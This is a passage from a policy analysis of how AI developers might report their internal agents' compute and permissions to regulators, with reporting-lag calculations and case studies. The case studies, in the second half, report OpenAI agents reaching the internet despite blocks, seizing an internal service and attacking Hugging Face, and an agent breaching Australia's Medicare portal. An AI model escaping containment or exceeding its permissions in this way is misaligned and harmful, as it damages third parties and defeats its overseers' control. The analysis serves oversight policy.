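The last figure is very likely too high for ordinary use. The agents in that project existed to train models, while many of the 30,000 agents presumably write software and seldom start a training job. But experiments could easily use more compute than inference. The incident with the debugging flag shows that Anthropic can have tens of thousands of training jobs running or starting at once. If 30,000 such jobs used one chip each and agents had launched a tenth of them, the agents' jobs alone would take 3,000 chips, as many as the highest estimate based on writing speed.

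An outsider who knows how many researchers OpenAI has can do a similar calculation from its figures. The calculation needs the average use per researcher, which is well above the median because of the heaviest users. At least 10% of researchers use $23,000 a day or more, and at least another 40% use $2,400 or more, so even if everyone else used nothing, the average would be about $3,260. For a hypothetical 1,000 researchers, that is $3.26 million a day. Renting an H100-equivalent at $1.50 an hour costs $36 a day, so $3.26 million would rent about 90,000 of them for a day, or 18,000 to 54,000 after removing the same margins as for Anthropic.

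The highest estimate for Anthropic is more than a thousand times the lowest. An outsider relying on such estimates could not tell whether a company had doubled its agents' compute, or even increased it tenfold.

### Epoch AI's estimates of total compute

Researchers have estimated companies' total compute much more successfully. Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025 cover research as well as serving customers.

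| Developer | Median estimate, in H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's disclosure of its electrical capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo on Anthropic's electrical capacity |
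| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |

Epoch AI starts its estimate for OpenAI from the company's disclosed capacity of 1.9 gigawatts. It allows for rounding and for a small chance that the figure includes power for cooling and other overheads as well as computing equipment. It then assumes that OpenAI added Nvidia chips in roughly the proportions Nvidia was selling them, and divides the power by what each type of chip draws inside a server. It converts the chips into H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion in 2025 gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, which is close to the estimate based on power.

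The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. The main source is a memo from OpenAI to its investors, which puts Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. It assumes that Amazon's Trainium chips make up about half of Anthropic's capacity, measured by power. Epoch AI also widens the error range because OpenAI may be biased.

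Google and Meta own large numbers of chips but use many of them for advertising, recommendations or cloud customers, so Epoch AI has to judge what fraction goes to each company's AI lab. It puts DeepMind's share of Google's working chips between 32% and 67%, and calls its estimate of the Meta lab's share "vibe-sy".

How developers divide their compute between research and customers is also known only roughly. OpenAI spent about $8 billion on compute for research and development in 2025, half of its total compute spending. Epoch AI converts that $8 billion to about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic spent most of its compute budget on research and training. Epoch AI infers that DeepMind uses on the order of a million H100-equivalents for research, based partly on a line in Alphabet's accounts that also includes staff, legal and philanthropic costs.

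Epoch AI's method can't separate agents' compute from the rest, because none of this evidence shows whether a person or an agent started a job. It is also unclear whether the companies count their coding agents' inference as research or with the rest of their inference.

Even growth in the total could go unnoticed. If Anthropic rented 100,000 more chips for its agents, the increase would be hard to detect in an estimate whose 90% interval is about 880,000 chips wide.

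### A ceiling on AI-driven research

Anthropic's two safety percentages allow a tighter limit than any of these methods. Let *x* be the share of its research and development compute that went to AI-driven research in the July sample week, and let *s* be the share of the remaining compute that went to safety. Safety took 12% of the AI-driven part and 6% of the whole, so:

0.12*x* + *s*(1 − *x*) = 0.06

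Since *s* can't be less than zero, *x* can't be more than 0.5. AI-driven research therefore used at most about half of the compute, or about 57% allowing for rounding. This assumes that Anthropic calculated both percentages the same way and that the 6% covers all of its research, including the AI-driven part.

If Anthropic still had 1.19 million H100-equivalents in July and used more than half of them for research, AI-driven research could have used up to 300,000 under the lower assumption about research's share, or nearly 600,000 if research took all of them. The true upper limit is probably higher, because Anthropic has rented from additional suppliers since then. It is too high to rule out even the implausible estimate of 440,000 chips.

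But one more percentage would replace the ceiling with an answer. If Anthropic published *s*, anyone could calculate *x*:

| Safety share of the remaining research compute (*s*) | AI-driven share of all research compute (*x*) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 40% |
| 4% | 25% |
| 5% | 14% |

The difference between 4% and 5% changes the result a great deal, so Anthropic would have to publish all three percentages to at least one decimal place. Readers would then know what share of the company's research compute AI-driven work used that week, without learning how many chips the company has. They still wouldn't know how much compute the agents had been allowed to use.

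Anthropic may be reluctant to publish because competitors could do the same calculation. It heavily redacted METR's November study of how fast Anthropic's research is accelerating. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and promised that the company would publish its own analysis within weeks.

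## Whether a report would arrive in time to act on

A complete and accurate report on internal agents can still arrive too late to prevent harm. Under a quarterly reporting rule, an official would typically learn of a change in agents' compute about three months after it happened. Two incidents from 2026 suggest that stricter deadlines would only partly solve this, because much of the delay came before the developer understood what its own agents were doing.

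### Calculating the reporting lag

Suppose a developer increases its agents' compute grant partway through a reporting period. Nobody outside hears of it until the period ends, the developer prepares its report and an official reads it. With *T* days between reports, *p* days for preparation and *r* days for reading:

Average reporting lag = *T*/2 + *p* + *r*

Longest reporting lag = *T* + *p* + *r*

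The increase could come on any day of the reporting period, so the wait for the period to end averages *T*/2. With quarterly reports, *T* is about 90 days. If preparation takes 14 days and reading takes 30, the average lag is 89 days and the longest is 134. The 14 and 30 days are assumptions. The page where Cal OES accepts internal-use summaries doesn't give a target time for reading them.

By the same formulas, the latest figure the official has read is 89 days old on average, and 134 days old just before the official finishes the next report. If the grant doubled every 60 days, it would be about 2.8 times its reported size at 89 days (2^(89/60)) and 4.7 times at 134 days. The 60-day doubling time is another assumption, but it isn't extreme. The list-price value of the coding agents' work for OpenAI's median researcher roughly quadrupled between mid-August and October, although that measures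 use, not a grant.

These results assume that the developer reports the grant as it stood on the last day of the quarter. If it reported the quarter's average instead, the actual grant would already be 1.6 times the reported figure on that day, and 2.7 times the reported figure when the official finished reading the report 44 days later.

More frequent reports would help a good deal.

| Schedule | *T* | *p* | *r* | Average lag | Longest lag | Grant at longest lag, relative to report |
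|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 90 | 14 | 30 | 89 days | 134 days | 4.7 times |
| Quarterly, filed at New York's deadline | 90 | 30 | 30 | 105 days | 150 days | 5.7 times |
| Monthly | 30 | 7 | 14 | 36 days | 51 days | 1.8 times |
| Weekly, from automatic logs | 7 | 1 | 7 | 11.5 days | 15 days | 1.2 times |

Compute figures suit the shorter schedules better than risk assessments do, because they take less work to prepare.

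After reading a report, the official may still need to ask what an increase is for. The Commerce Department's abandoned reporting rule would have given companies 30 days to answer such questions. If companies took the full 30 days, an informed decision under a quarterly system would come an average of 119 days after the increase, and as many as 164.

### Reports triggered by a change

Charnock and colleagues propose a report whenever a developer significantly changes how it uses its internal models, or every 90 days, whichever is sooner. They don't say how soon after a change the report is due. Delaney and colleagues would give developers 14 days to report after a change or an unforeseen incident invalidates their safety case. They also keep the quarterly report, in case many small changes add up to a large one.

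If a developer files 14 days after a change and the official takes 30 days to read the report, the lag is 44 days. A grant that doubled every 60 days would by then be 1.7 times its reported size. If the official read urgent reports in a week, the lag would fall to 21 days.

But the developer has to recognise a change to report it promptly. If it reported half of all important changes promptly and the other half only in the next quarterly report, the average lag would be about 67 days, and the longest would still be 134. The changes it missed could also be the most dangerous ones.

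| Timetable | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Does the developer judge whether the clock has started? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 internal-use summary | The calendar | Every three months, or the developer's own schedule | No |
| New York internal-use summary | The end of the quarter | 30 days | No |
| Charnock and colleagues | A significant change, or 90 days without a report | Not specified | Yes, for a change |
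| Delaney and colleagues | An invalidated safety case, with a quarterly backstop | 14 days after the case fails | Yes, for the safety case |
| SB 53 incident report | Discovery of a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Yes |
| New York incident report | Reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | Yes |
| EU Code incident report | Awareness of a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Yes |

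### Who decides that a change is significant

In every triggered system in the table, the developer is the first to judge whether a report is due. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that this relies on companies to monitor themselves, and that frequent triggers could strain staff or encourage rushed reports. They leave the definition of "significant change" to later work. A fixed schedule is easier to enforce, because an official can tell from the date alone that a report is late.

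Delaney and colleagues offer a more precise test: the developer updates its safety case if the risk from a system's means, motive or opportunity has increased. Adding one tool, fixing a bug or changing a prompt would not usually require an update. But the developer still decides whether the risk has increased, and a company that has just expanded its agents' powers presumably believed this was safe. Charnock and colleagues would partly address this by requiring developers to report new privileged uses even when they think the old safety case covers them.

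A numerical trigger would leave less room for judgement. A developer might have to report whenever its agents' compute had risen 50% since the last report, or whenever it removed an approval requirement from the permission list. If the agents' compute doubled every 60 days, it would rise 50% about every 35 days. Allowing for the time to prepare and read each report, it would never be more than 2.5 times the amount in the latest report an official had read. However, the 50% threshold is arbitrary, and a developer whose agents' compute grew that fast would file about ten reports a year.

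The label a company gives an event can matter as much as the deadline. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that OpenAI treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident but treated a case involving a wiki more like a research finding. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki case for weeks before it became public. OpenAI said there was no clear standard for reporting misalignment, but The Next Web points out that the company had signed the EU Code, which gives companies five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

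### Claude Mythos Preview

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, according to company documentation cited by Delaney and colleagues. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, 42 days later.

A summary covering January to March, prepared in 14 days, would have reached the regulator on 14 April, a week after the announcement. A developer can choose other filing dates, but if the model's first day of use were equally likely to fall on any day of a 90-day cycle, the summary would have only a 31% chance of arriving before the announcement. The official could not finish reading it by then, because preparation and reading alone take 44 days.

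A report triggered on 24 February would have been due on 10 March. The official would have finished reading it on 17 March if that took a week, or on 9 April if it took 30 days. Anthropic could have sent a brief notice sooner, since it ran a 24-hour alignment review before using the model widely in-house.

Delaney and colleagues think the period between internal use and release has shortened since GPT-4. If so, quarterly reports will increasingly arrive after the public has heard of a model. The reports would matter more for models that companies never release.

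### The attack on Hugging Face

One such model was responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. The report also describes warning signs from weeks before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents got internet access that OpenAI had tried to block | An internal team noticed some instances |
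| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert | Responders traced it to a hacking evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Responders knew, but the leaders of incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communication with one another |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations | OpenAI |
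| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI had not yet made the connection |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked the attack to its agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role | The public |

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement when it disclosed the attack. For five days the public knew that an autonomous agent had carried out the attack, but not whose agent it was.

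On the earlier assumptions, OpenAI would have filed a summary for April to June on 14 July, the day after the attack ended. An update triggered by the 27 June alert would have been due on 11 July, the day the attack began. Only the signs from late May came early enough for an official to act on a report before the attack. An update triggered on 26 May would have been due on 9 June, and an official could have finished reading it on 9 July. This assumes that OpenAI would have recognised the May events as invalidating its safety case, but a month later its staff saw no need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

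METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI made the connection. The investigators first arrived at OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days there in total. They used roughly $400,000 of free API credits, largely because they needed AI agents to help analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the signs in May and the company's own response.

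Thirty days of reading may be realistic for a complicated case. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months, but that a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

### The Medicare portal

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and messages released in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

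| Event | Date in Australia | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 83 |
| Cybersecurity staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 88 |
| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 19 September | 92 |

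Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the more widely quoted figure of 84 days. That count runs from 18 June, the American date of the breach, to 10 September, the Australian date of the email. Using the same country's dates for both events gives 83 days.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. The Australian government then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office. Part of that delay came from the agency's public inbox, which staff checked once a day. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that there had been no notification until 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

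A 15-day deadline running from 12 August would have required a report by 27 August, two weeks before the email. A five-day deadline would have required one 24 days before the email. Neither would have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner, since it did so by searching back through billions of agent runs. An SB 53 incident report would also have gone to California, assuming the breach met the law's definition.

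OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that OpenAI had learned it was better "to inform even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Voluntary disclosure was therefore useful even though it came late, but depending on it is worrying because a government might never learn of a breach that a company doesn't report.

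### Whether compute or permission figures would have helped

A compute figure would almost certainly not have warned anyone about either incident. METR says OpenAI's July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The evaluation was authorised by OpenAI, so the chip time it used would have appeared in a report as ordinary testing. The Medicare job presumably used far too little compute for anyone to notice.

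A permission list might have done better, because permissions often stay the same for months. If the arrangements for OpenAI's hacking evaluations were already in place on 31 March, a quarterly list would have reached an official by 14 April. The official could have finished reviewing it by 14 May, eight weeks before the attack. But the list would probably have shown that the agents had no open internet access, because that was what OpenAI intended. To learn anything useful, the official would have had to ask how OpenAI had tested that restriction.

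The Medicare agent lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models. A list showing this, and showing that such agents could contact live websites without a person's approval, would have identified the risk in advance. The list wouldn't have named Medicare, but an official could have asked why the company needed to run agents this way.

An outside warning came before the Hugging Face attack but was not enough to prevent it. In May, METR concluded in its cross-company report that internal agents, including OpenAI's, could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. The attack was a different kind of event, since the agents were already running in an authorised evaluation, but the warning was close enough to justify checking how well such evaluations were contained.

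In July, OpenAI's agents went from reaching the internet to attacking Hugging Face in about three days. Even a weekly report would have been too slow, so stopping them depended on OpenAI's own monitoring. Compute figures might give more useful warning of a gradual shift, such as agents taking over most of a company's experiments over a year.

### What a recipient could do

An official who reads an alarming report in time still needs the power to act on it. SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek penalties for violations, but it does not let anyone order a developer to cut a compute grant, restore an approval requirement or stop a training run. If a developer honestly reported that its agents could launch any job they liked, and its framework allowed this, Cal OES could ask questions but could not require a change.

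The European Commission has more power. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. Withdrawing a model from sale would not stop the company from using it internally, so the power to make a provider reduce the risk matters more for internal agents. But the Commission would have to overcome the argument that the act doesn't cover a model used only inside an American company.

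Public pressure depends on public reports, and California's internal-use summaries are confidential. Public pressure can work quickly once people know about an incident. Prime Minister Albanese raised the Medicare breach with OpenAI within days of his office learning of it, and Sam Altman acknowledged that the company's protocols had not been good enough. But that harm had already occurred, and a rise in GPU-hours would be unlikely to get a prime minister's attention.

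Developers can act fastest. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all workloads using the prototype's model family by 23 July, three days after tracing the attack, although it found and stopped one more version on 29 July. It also paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and kept a larger run on hold. Mowshowitz quotes Altman as saying, "I think it is a good time to slow down." The shutdown shows that a company can stop its agents within days if it wants to. OpenAI could also have stopped them on 27 June, but its staff decided against it.

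### Thresholds that trigger limits

A threshold agreed in advance would speed up the decision. If a company had promised to restore human approval once agents launched more than half of its experiments, an official could check whether it had done so without first arguing about how much automation was too much.

Bodkin and colleagues noted that Anthropic and OpenAI have attached no such threshold to their published metrics, and they think it would be hard to say what value indicated excessive risk. In a survey they cite, one AI researcher warned that the more concrete a red line was, the less it would relate to the danger of runaway progress. For example, companies might agree to a limit on GPU-hours and then make their agents far more capable within it.

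Their own proposal, the comprehension audit, bases the limit on whether people understand the work. Independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as a change to a training recipe, and question the staff responsible, who must explain it without help from AI. If nobody can explain an important part, the staff fail the audit, and the company must pause both internal use and public release of anything that depends on that work until they have fixed the problem. A team that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release systems, and the company may have to withdraw earlier ones.

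This gives a clear consequence that an ordinary report lacks, and it could start soon at a company that already admits embedded evaluators. The auditors would also need compute figures to see how the company allocates its research compute. But the audit would not catch most individual problems. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of them, while hundreds of others might go unexamined. If only 5% would fail, the auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance.

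A team could also pass the audit while its agents remained dangerous. Researchers might fully understand an experiment without knowing that the agents running it had found a way onto the internet. The audit tests one condition for good oversight, and the others would still require a limit on permissions or compute.

Bodkin and colleagues mention two other proposals, both from Lifland and colleagues, that bear more directly on timing: a cap on compute for research into AI capabilities, and a compulsory delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. A delay would let officials read the report before the change took effect. If the report took 14 days to prepare and 30 to read, a 44-day delay would give officials enough time to finish reading it, but not to question the company about it.

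Companies would have good reason to object to a 44-day wait before every increase in an agent's budget. A government could require advance notice only for a few large steps, such as letting agents start major training runs without approval, and accept reports afterwards for everything else. Even then, it would need the power to extend the wait, because otherwise a company could go ahead after 44 days.

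### The value of late reports

Supporters of reporting can reply that a report can be useful even if it arrives too late to stop a particular change. A manager who expects to explain an agent's permissions to a regulator in three months may be more careful about granting them today. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. The effect should be greater if the report has to include specific permissions and someone might check them than if it is a vague summary that few people may read and nobody can act on.

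Late figures also establish a baseline. If several reports show that a company's agents have doubled their compute every 60 days, an official can multiply an 89-day-old figure by 2.8 to estimate the present amount. This estimate will be wrong if the growth rate changes. If the doubling time fell to 30 days just after the latest reported date, the official's estimate 134 days later would be too low by a factor of 4.7. A baseline is therefore more useful for spotting slow trends than during the sudden acceleration that worries many supporters of reporting.

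The reply is most convincing about legislation, because legislators work over months or years. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, and its government may introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The facts of the Medicare breach can inform that work despite the 83-day delay. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, called it a mistake that the law did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

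Both debates followed incidents, so they are weaker evidence that routine compute reports would influence lawmakers. But legislators who wanted to cap agents' compute would first need to know how much agents already use and how fast that use is growing. They could learn both from a year of quarterly figures, even if every report arrived 134 days late.
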